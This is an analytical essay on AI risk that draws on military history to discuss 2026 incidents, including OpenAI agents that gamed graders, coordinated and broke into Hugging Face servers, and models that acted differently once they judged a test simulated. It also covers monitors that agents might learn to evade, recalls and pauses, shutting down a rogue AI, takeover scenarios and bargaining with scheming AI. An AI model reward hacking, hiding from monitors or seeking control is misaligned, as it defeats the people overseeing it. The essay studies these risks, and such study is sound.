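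Rehearsals have a further weakness when the subject can tell that it is in one. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their lower rates don't show what either would do if it believed the situation was real. All three rates are probably also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

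Simulations are more informative when researchers change one thing and compare the results. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, and none of its released models carried out the attack. A variant deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It also fits what OpenAI found in its own training runs, although it can't prove that the same thing happened there.

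A rehearsal can also give the right answer and make no difference, like the French war games before 1940.

### Fixes that hide problems

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works for alignment, so they should focus on how it could fail. For example, a fix can make problems harder to see.

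The essay imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before, and the product gets worse over time because nobody sees what needs fixing. The essay makes the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's behaviour and training favours whatever they rate highly. The method fixes some problems, but it also favours faults that the raters overlook, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive them.

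Learning from failure can also break down when people don't know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, test it, find that it works and publish the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. More testing of the generator wouldn't prompt them to ask. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its limits. The company's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

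The essay considers the objection that large organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. Its answer is that humanity survived because wiping people out was hard with twentieth-century technology. Hidden problems usually came to light after a disaster, and the disasters were survivable.

The events of 2026 only partly confirm the essay's fears. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. It also reports that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to disguise its thinking. But OpenAI's agents wrote quite openly about their cheating, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers as well as automated graders. Human feedback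 had not hidden this problem, but that is only modest reassurance because nobody can count the problems that did stay hidden.

The essay's argument helps separate good fixes from risky ones. A company that removes an agent's route to the internet can still see the agent's attempts to get out, but if it penalises the agent whenever a monitor catches it, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor. OpenAI plans both tighter isolation and more training against misbehaviour, so it could make both kinds of change. Anthropic seems aware of the danger, because it adapted the monitor it uses during training to give models no incentive to evade it.

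### What changed, and how long the lessons might last

In some respects the response was fast. Within about six weeks of the end of the attack, two companies had disclosed incidents of their own and outsiders had published an investigation based on raw records. The US Army responded far more slowly after Vietnam, although reforming an army is harder than publishing a report.

OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and restricted network access for its experiments. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to cover every model connected to tools. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. That rule would probably have stopped the June run.

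OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the people who built the monitoring knew what had happened in July, so the figure is better evidence that it would catch a repeat of that incident than that it would catch a different one.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added monitoring that can block an action before it happens. It now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution and to tell the model what is off limits. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic also supports a verifiable way for companies to slow development together.

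All of this depended on companies disclosing what they knew. Information from Hugging Face helped OpenAI confirm that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI went public. If either company had kept quiet, several of these incidents might still be unknown. Both investigations also needed the company's consent, which is why Wijk and colleagues worried about deterring companies.

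Checking that a test has a solution should remain worthwhile however capable the model is, but learning from the next incident may be harder. The July investigation relied heavily on agents that wrote down what they were doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts the investigation of past incidents as one of the main parts of oversight, and examines how oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

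Cotra doubts that better-secured test environments will be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on them a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look just as hard for weaknesses. She wants common rules enforced on every company.

Cotra also fears that what happened in July may have been the last clear warning. The agents put most of their effort into fooling a scorer and very little into hiding from people. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a secret foothold inside an AI company, which could eventually grow into a takeover. Those agents could cover their tracks better than the July agents did, and companies might play down what they found.

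Greater capability doesn't always bring worse behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison and also the most willing to admit that the systems in the incident transcripts were real. But people can learn only from failures they survive and notice, much as RAND's evidence of recovery came only from periods that governments had survived. Failures that AI systems hide well will be missing from the record. If Cotra is right, a quiet year after July could mean that the new safeguards were working or that the agents had become better at hiding, and people could not tell which from the number of reported incidents.

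## Withdrawing before a decisive failure

The United States withdrew from Vietnam and Afghanistan after years of evidence that its approach was failing. People who want to withdraw from dangerous AI can't wait for evidence that strong, because a decisive failure would leave them unable to withdraw. They would have to act on warnings, and an early withdrawal will tend to look like an overreaction, since nobody can point to the disaster it prevented.

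Withdrawal from AI can take three forms. A company can take a released model off the market. Companies or governments can slow or stop the development of more capable systems. And if a system is already out of control, people can try to shut it down, although by then they may no longer be able to.

### Taking a released model off the market

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos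 and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned the next day in a slightly reduced form. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that the model would pass some routine tasks, such as debugging, to an older model.

The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market within about a day and return it three weeks later. Customers used the models over the internet and never had copies, so Anthropic only had to shut off access. But the order didn't require the company to delete either model or stop working on their successors. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month ran a model that OpenAI had never released, so a recall of this kind would not have stopped them.

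The evidence behind the order was also thin, at least by Anthropic's account. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

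Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because the government had no formal tests or agreed thresholds and used export controls for a purpose they were not designed for. It also cites an official who wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a better reason for a temporary recall than the jailbreak alone, because the delay can help even if the model is not permanently unsafe.

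Anthropic and Transformer accept that the government should be able to block dangerous models under rules set in advance. The administration completed a framework in August but reportedly kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Secret rules are better than none if they let officials act quickly, but companies can't prepare for a threshold they don't know about.

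### Slowing or stopping development

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced development after the attack while it strengthened its safeguards. This suggests that a company can slow down after a warning shot even in a competitive market. But this was one company's decision, and OpenAI could reverse it at any time.

OpenAI's leaders have doubted that anyone could stop the development of superintelligence for good. In a 2023 essay on its governance, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called preventing it "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more groups were trying. Even worldwide surveillance, they wrote, might not be enough. A voluntary agreement among today's leading companies wouldn't remove these obstacles, because it wouldn't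 bind a new competitor that could build it more cheaply.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of governments, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI. Because the members wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips to check that everyone complied.

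The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a temporary pause in AI development. In its main scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause development when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans.

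During the pause, huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment. Nobody has to assume they are trustworthy. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

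Under Plan A, people give AI systems the final say over such things as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons once they are very certain that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040. People can back out of the plan before that handover but perhaps not after it. The plan therefore still includes a first critical try, but postpones it and gives people far more time to prepare.

Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for much longer. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lapsed after a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous system in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university laboratory could eventually train a system that now requires a city-sized data centre, and inspectors would then have far too many places to search.

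### Shutting down a system already out of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides loss-of-control incidents into those where people could regain control at extreme cost and those where they could not regain it at all. This is close to the distinction between recoverable and decisive failure. He offers a response plan only for the first group, because no response would work for the second.

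Responders would start with measures inside a single data centre. If those failed, they could disconnect networks and whole groups of data centres. As a last resort, they could cut off power and industrial production, which would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A foreign army can withdraw from a war without cutting off electricity at home, but people fighting an AI would be damaging the infrastructure they depend on.

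Some incidents might involve no hostile intent, such as when many AI systems react to one another too quickly for people to follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these, like the rules that halt share trading during a crash. Disconnecting the systems may be enough to end the problem, and people can then reconnect them. Against an AI that is working to stay outside human control, he would keep each measure in place until somebody had verified that the threat was gone.

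Containing the system is therefore not enough, because people who lift the restrictions before removing the threat will face it again. This happened to OpenAI on a small scale when its agents set up a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When the program detects that people are relaxing their restrictions, it restarts the AI, which can then use what it learned from its first attempt. People could prevent this by keeping the networks off indefinitely or replacing the hardware, but he doubts they would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

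Michael Vermeer of RAND looked for emergency measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three:

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions high above the ground could damage the electronics and power lines that the AI needs.
- **A global internet shutdown.** This could slow the AI's spread, but the internet has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be complete, and essential services depend on it.
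- **Specialised AI tools.** A "hunter/killer" AI could search for the rogue system and delete it, or simple self-copying programs could compete with it for computing power. These tools don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

His figures show that the first option is impractical. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the Earth's land, which covers about 150 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and many data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread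 around the world, which makes prevention the priority.

Governments might also act too late. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Identifying who is responsible can take time. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

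Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about preparation. He suggests power switches that only a person can physically operate, and robots that won't run without authorisation built into their hardware. Reserves of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders might be more willing to order one. These measures raise *r* in the retry formula, and governments could begin them without an agreement with China. But people would have to identify every important weakness before a very capable AI found it. The measures are more convincing as protection against the first systems that escape than against a superintelligence.

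### Why the option shrinks

Every form of withdrawal gets harder as people come to depend on AI. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when the government ordered the June recall, but they could still use older models and competitors' products. A recall would be much harder if hospitals and power companies could no longer run without the model. Plan A would create a similar problem by paying every American a dividend tied to computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so a government that wanted to shut down the data centres would be asking voters to give up most of their income.

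Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the model. It can stop offering the download, but it can't retrieve existing copies, and anyone who has one can run the model without the developer's help. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models, and quotes the consultant Joseph Hoefer, who says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify open models with little oversight, so problems with them may be harder to detect.

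Even a successful withdrawal reduces the danger less when competitors continue. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a decisive failure. The chance that at least one of them causes one is about 41%. If one developer withdraws, it falls to 34%, and if four withdraw, to 10%. The first developer to stop bears the full loss from stopping but removes only a small part of the danger. The benefit could be smaller still if its customers and staff moved to a less careful company, or larger if it had been the most reckless of the five.

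### A pause that can't be repeated

A failed pause might leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument about Plan A in *AI 2040*, which holds back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough computing power to start one.

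The plan's safeguard is a promise of mutual destruction. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. If either side cheats, the other destroys the cheat's computing power. Forethought mainly doubts that a government would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the honest side from punishing the cheat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

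Forethought therefore leans towards the reverse approach, in which governments restrict computing power and let software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, they could build more data centres, whereas few governments would agree to demolish existing ones. But software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

This objection matters more when the danger without a pause is lower. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse, but a failed pause could be a disaster if the risk were 10% and no explosion would otherwise have happened. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall. Its argument is a good reason to design a pause so that people could survive its collapse, but a weaker reason not to pause at all, because developers who never pause may reach the same danger sooner and less prepared.

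### What a pause would cost

Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety, doubts that people would learn much during the pause. He regards alignment research as ordinary work on making AI more capable, and he thinks researchers won't find anything deep without contact with the relevant systems. One of his readers replied that under Plan A the pause starts when very capable systems already exist, and that researchers would study those. This answers the objection as Decker states it. Researchers still couldn't study the superintelligence that comes afterwards, but without a pause they couldn't do that safely either, and they would have less time to learn from the systems they had.

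Decker also fears that a delay would let less careful companies catch up with the present leaders, and would prefer a monopoly. The same reader pointed out that Plan A slows everyone down, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could make its owner a dictator. But Forethought's analysis gives Decker some support, though his worry is much stronger if the pause fails than if it lasts. Plan A makes research public and brings China close to the United States in computing power, so if the deal broke down, the race would resume with more competitors near the front.

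A pause would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 even under Plan A, because AI systems at the level of human geniuses would still be working. If those systems achieved less than he hopes, people would die of diseases that a faster programme might have cured. Humanity as a whole can usually recover from a delay, because development can start again, unless something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. Alexander thinks these considerations justify waiting for decades at most.

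### Withdrawing alone

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation at home and hand Chinese companies a victory. By then OpenAI had become the second company affected, having agreed under government pressure to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of vetted users. The warning is a serious objection to permanent restrictions that apply to one country, but a less serious one to a three-week recall, which is too short for a competitor to gain much.

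A country that stopped development alone would also get less protection than an army gets by going home. The Taliban's victory in 2021 gave them control only of Afghanistan, but a misaligned superintelligence built in China would endanger Americans as much as one built in California. This shared danger is a strong reason to seek a joint agreement. It also weakens the case for racing, because neither country would gain anything by building a superintelligence first if neither knew how to control it.

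## Opponents with and without political aims

China and the United States can bargain over AI because each wants things that the other can grant or refuse. Premise 4 concerns opponents that are political in a stronger sense, because they seek to change who rules or on what terms and compete for people's support. According to the premise, some lessons of counterinsurgency work only against such opponents. That matters for AI if a dangerous system might have no political aims, or might want power without needing anyone's support to get it.

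### Why counterinsurgents treat the enemy as political

David Galula, a French officer who had observed the Chinese Communists and fought in Algeria, set out the political view in a 1964 book. Classics of Strategy's *David Galula, Counterinsurgency Warfare* explains that he contrasted insurgency with ordinary war, in which politicians set the goals, then stay in the background until the fighting ends. In an insurgency, both sides need the population, so political work never stops, and soldiers may have to serve as teachers, nurses and engineers.

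Insurgents start with a cause, preferably one the government can't adopt, but Galula didn't expect the cause to hold people's loyalty for long. According to the summary of his rules in Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (2007), people choose a side by asking which one will win and which one threatens them most.

The US Army manual *FM 3-24* (2006), which Nagl helped write, calls political power "the central issue" for both sides. According to the manual, a government has won when people accept its legitimacy and stop supporting the insurgents, actively or passively. Killing insurgents can't achieve this by itself, and careless killing makes it harder, because people whose relatives were killed by government forces may take up arms.

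Grievances bring in recruits who don't share the leaders' aims. In some Baghdad neighbourhoods in 2004, fighters were angry about sewers, water, electricity and rubbish collection, while the Ba'athists wanted to expel the Americans and keep power in Sunni Arab hands. A government could have won over some of the fighters by repairing the sewers, without conceding anything to the Ba'athists.

Political opponents can also make deals. In Malaya the authorities paid rewards to insurgents who helped them against their former comrades, and informally gave them amnesty. Austin Long's *On "Other War"* (2006), a survey of five decades of RAND research, judges that this worked very well. A similar programme in Vietnam, Chieu Hoi, was less successful but still removed thousands of insurgents from the war at fairly low cost. Russia made a larger bargain in Chechnya. It gave the former rebel Akhmat Kadyrov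 and his son Ramzan control of the region, and in return they suppressed the remaining militants (Connor, *Is Counterinsurgency Politically Possible?*, 2024).

A war can also end because one side no longer wants to fight it. The US Army counts loss of will among the reasons France withdrew from Algeria.

According to the manual, some insurgents join for money or adventure, and no political settlement would satisfy them. It also says that true extremists "must be killed or captured". The political approach can still work against a movement that includes such people, because the government can isolate them by satisfying the others. There would be much less division to exploit if the opponent were a million copies of one AI system that all wanted the same thing.

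### Whether consent or coercion wins

RAND researchers were already arguing about the political view in 1965, as American ground troops arrived in Vietnam. The economist Charles Wolf argued that insurgents can operate without popular agreement if they can readily get food and other inputs, whether by buying them or by threatening people. Development aid might even help insurgents by giving villagers more for them to take. Wolf therefore wanted the government to demand cooperation in exchange for aid. Some of his colleagues replied that coercion could feed the insurgency and start an escalation that a democracy could not win.

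Hazelton, in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), goes further than Wolf and argues that broad reforms and popular support matter little. In her account, governments defeat insurgencies partly by buying off rival elites, such as warlords and traditional rulers, at fairly low cost. They also control civilians by brute force, which cuts the flow of supplies to the insurgents, and use violence to break the insurgents' will and ability to continue. *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton, 2021) tests the idea on five campaigns whose success people often credit to good government, including those in Malaya, Greece and Oman.

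Malaya is the best known of these. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the British detained more than 34,000 people there without trial and forced half a million rural Chinese to move. They turned to winning people over only after they had gained the upper hand, by 1953. The essay says the British sought acquiescence, whereas American doctrine seeks consent. It describes the British methods as illegal and immoral, and doesn't recommend that the United States copy them.

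But harshness often fails. The Soviet army massacred civilians in Afghanistan and still lost. Sudan's repression of the south strengthened resistance, and 99% of southern voters eventually chose independence. Connor thinks the best results come from combining force against the insurgents with a bargain among local elites, as in Chechnya. He also criticises Galula for assuming that most people start out neutral, when most Algerians probably favoured the insurgents.

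Coercion seems to explain Malaya better than consent does. If the same is true of other successes, premise 4 needs some adjustment, because different coercive methods depend on different traits of the enemy. A warlord accepts a bribe because he wants money or power. An insurgent surrenders under pressure because he fears what will happen if he doesn't. But cutting off supplies works against anything that needs supplies, whatever it wants. An AI system that depended on electricity and computers under human control would have that weakness even if it had no political aims.

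### Faults, adaptive opponents and political opponents

Some dangers, such as metal fatigue, involve no opponent. Bacteria have no motives, but they are adaptive opponents because they can evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Insurgents adapt too, but they also want to govern, so their enemies can offer them a share of power or compete with them for followers.

AI failures can fall into any of these groups, and the table places four of them.

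| Case | Adapts to countermeasures | Seeks control over people | Competes for people's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test environment left connected to the internet by mistake | No | No | No |
| A model whose training rewards evading a test | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| The agents that attacked Hugging Face | Yes | No, they wanted a score | No |
| A hypothetical AI that seeks control | Yes | Yes | Only if it needs people |

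The connection in the first row is an engineering fault. Once engineers close it, it stays closed, although a model inside the environment may search for another way out.

Training can produce an adaptive opponent without anyone, human or AI, intending it. If a model earns more reward by getting around a test than by doing the task, training makes that behaviour more common. When developers block one trick, training favours the next one that works. Negotiation and appeals to fairness have no effect on this process. Developers can change what it rewards, but they may not notice what they have been rewarding.

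The Hugging Face agents looked much more like insurgents. They had coordinators, recruits and a common cause, and some gave up their own chance of success for the others. The coordinators had to persuade other agents to help, which is a kind of politics. But the agents made no demands of OpenAI and had no interest in who ran it. Their cause came from tests that they couldn't pass honestly. Checking that every test has a solution therefore resembles the manual's advice to remove the causes of an insurgency, but it requires no concession and doesn't depend on the agents accepting anyone's authority.

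Agents with such a narrow aim may still seek power. Goldstein repeats a common argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that power and resources help an AI pursue almost any goal. The July agents took control of other people's servers because they thought it would help them get a better score. An agent with a longer task and greater abilities might find reasons to control much more.

The hypothetical AI in the last row wants what insurgents want, but it might not need their methods. It may have more in common with coup plotters, whom the US Army distinguishes from insurgents because they replace a country's leaders with little public support. The Army's manual also describes insurgents who stay hidden until they can win quickly, as Lenin's party did in 1917. Trying to win people's loyalty does little to stop plotters who don't rely on it.

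After seizing power, Lenin's party needed mass support to keep it. An AI that could run factories, power stations and security forces by itself might not, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If so, it would pursue a political aim without using political methods, so it would not meet the second half of the definition of a political opponent.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

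It may be hard to tell during a crisis which kind of opponent is responsible. RAND explored this problem in Robot Insurgency, the exercise mentioned in the previous section. It ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

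In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water supplies and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their aims.

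The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China if possible. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China over Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have been damaging.

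They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because these measures do not depend on what the attacker wants, they are especially useful early in a crisis, when officials may not know whether their opponent has political aims.

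Once the players knew they were facing an AI, they asked for an analysis of its motives and a way to communicate with it. They also looked for ways to attack it, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. Some suggested that civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

The exercise can't show whether talking to the AI would have worked, because the designers gave it no motives for the players to discover. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and four groups are too few to predict what a real government would do, though the runs are better evidence of what officials would want to know. RAND called the scenario an insurgency, but the AI in it never asked anyone for support.

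### How an AI could come to need politics

A dangerous AI that cares nothing for people may still need them for a while to supply its electricity, replace its broken chips and pay its bills. It might hire people, deceive them, threaten them or convince them that it deserves their help. People could refuse or report it to the authorities, so the AI and the authorities would both have reason to compete for their cooperation. As Wolf argued about villagers, it wouldn't matter whether the cooperation was sincere.

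AI systems might also disagree with each other. A government could then ally with one system against the rest, as Russia did with the Kadyrovs, or let a system keep running in return for information about others, as the British did with insurgents in Malaya. Goldstein suggests building AI systems in many different ways to make it harder for them to act together. Even the July attack gives this idea a little support, since one recruit stalled before it gave up its own task. But agents that share most of their training may not stay divided for long.

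Goldstein also imagines people and AI systems as something like two ethnic groups in one country. AI systems might begin by going on strike at the companies they work for, then pool money and set up their own police. If they had few rights, they might start a civil war and fight it as guerrillas. In that world, the lessons of counterinsurgency would apply almost in full, because the AI systems would have grievances a government could address and leaders it could negotiate with.

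This is a good case for preparing political methods, but it holds only while people have something that AI systems need or can't easily take. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power for a similar reason. He says models of strategic conflict have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses almost nothing in such conflict. Political methods might therefore be useful against AI systems that come before a superintelligence but fail against the superintelligence itself.

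### War as a failure to bargain

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Its premise is that war destroys things both sides want, so both could usually do better by agreeing in advance how to divide them.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d*, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes whatever is left. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so if they avoid war they have *d* more to share. If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would prefer any agreement that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 and B the rest.

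Goldstein then asks why wars happen at all, and discusses three reasons that he thinks are especially likely to apply to people and AI.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. In the same example, suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance, while B still thinks A's chance is 50%. A now won't accept less than 0.64, and B won't offer more than 0.6, so they can't agree. Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) into its chance of winning a war, and there have been no wars between people and AI to learn from. People may also be overconfident if they think of AI systems as obedient tools and see no need to bargain.

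In this model, more destructive wars are easier to avoid. If war destroyed half of everything, even complete disagreement about the odds of winning wouldn't rule out an agreement. But this assumes that the destruction hurts both sides. An AI might lose very little from a war that ruined farmland and hospitals, and then the two sides would have less to gain from peace.

A change in the balance of power can cause war even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose people and AI systems have resources worth 1 to divide now and another 1 to divide later. War again destroys a fifth, and whoever wins a war now keeps what is left of both. People have an 80% chance of winning now, but only 20% later.

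- **If people fight now,** they can expect 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28.
- **If they keep the peace,** they can get at most 1 now. Later, the AI systems need to offer them only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to make fighting not worthwhile. The total is 1.16.

People would therefore do better to attack at once. Yet both sides would prefer a third outcome, in which people take everything now and the AI systems give them 0.3 later. People would get 1.3 instead of 1.28, and the AI systems would get 0.7 instead of the 0.32 expected from a war now. But once the AI systems were stronger, they would have no reason to give people more than 0.16. People can foresee this, so a promise of 0.3 doesn't prevent the war.

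Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state striking before its rival could grow stronger. He expects AI's power to grow as developers use more data and computing power, perhaps suddenly if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Sudden changes are more dangerous because gradual ones may leave time to renegotiate. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, an agreement to give people an off-switch would settle who is stronger from then on, so an AI with other plans would be reluctant to accept it.

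Finally, the two sides may fail to keep a war limited. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. The two sides would then have difficulty finding any limit that both recognised and wanted the other to respect.

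His remedies include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. A limit on growth addresses the shift in power most directly, and Plan A in *AI 2040* includes one. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that any war might stay within its borders. That seems much riskier, because it would give a possible enemy the kind of refuge that Pakistan gave the Taliban.

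### Deals, legal rights and promises

People could try to reduce the danger by giving AI systems more to gain from peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose letting them own property and make contracts. Goldstein connects this to the theory that countries are less likely to fight their trading partners, because war would interrupt the trade.

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers AI systems that have unwanted aims but are still too weak to take over. Such a system may not expect to get what it wants by waiting, because developers might soon replace it with one that has different aims. It might therefore agree to admit its aims or help with safety research in exchange for payment later.

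Both proposals depend on somebody keeping a promise. A contract normally binds a stronger party because courts and police can enforce it, but they couldn't enforce one against a superintelligence, which would need some other reason to keep its word.

A powerful AI system might still profit from trade with people, but this would protect them only while their work was worth more to it than the land and energy they used. Other powerful AI systems might punish it for breaking agreements, but only if they cared about agreements with people as well as those with each other. It might also value honesty, but then people would be safe largely because somebody had given it good aims, and the agreement itself would add little protection.

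The Taliban's behaviour after the February 2020 agreement with the United States shows how quickly a bargain can stop constraining the parties to it. Once the Americans had agreed to leave, the Taliban had less reason to settle with the government in Kabul. A superintelligence would gain a far greater advantage over people than the Taliban gained over Kabul.

Deals with weaker systems avoid much of this problem if the AI does its part first. People then have to keep only their own promise, and they will still be able to if things go well. Early deals should also require people to give up less. In the bargaining model, a system with a 2% chance of taking over would accept a little more than 2% of what it could win, but it would demand more as its chances improved.

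The AI would need a reason to trust the offer, however. Developers often invent situations to see how a model behaves, so the AI could easily mistake a real offer for another test. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation when it had access to real systems. That was an accident, but a model that knew about it would have some reason to doubt what developers said. A company could also change its mind after it got what it wanted, and an AI can't currently sue its developer. Legal rights for AIs might therefore do more to make people's promises believable than to make a superintelligence keep its promises.

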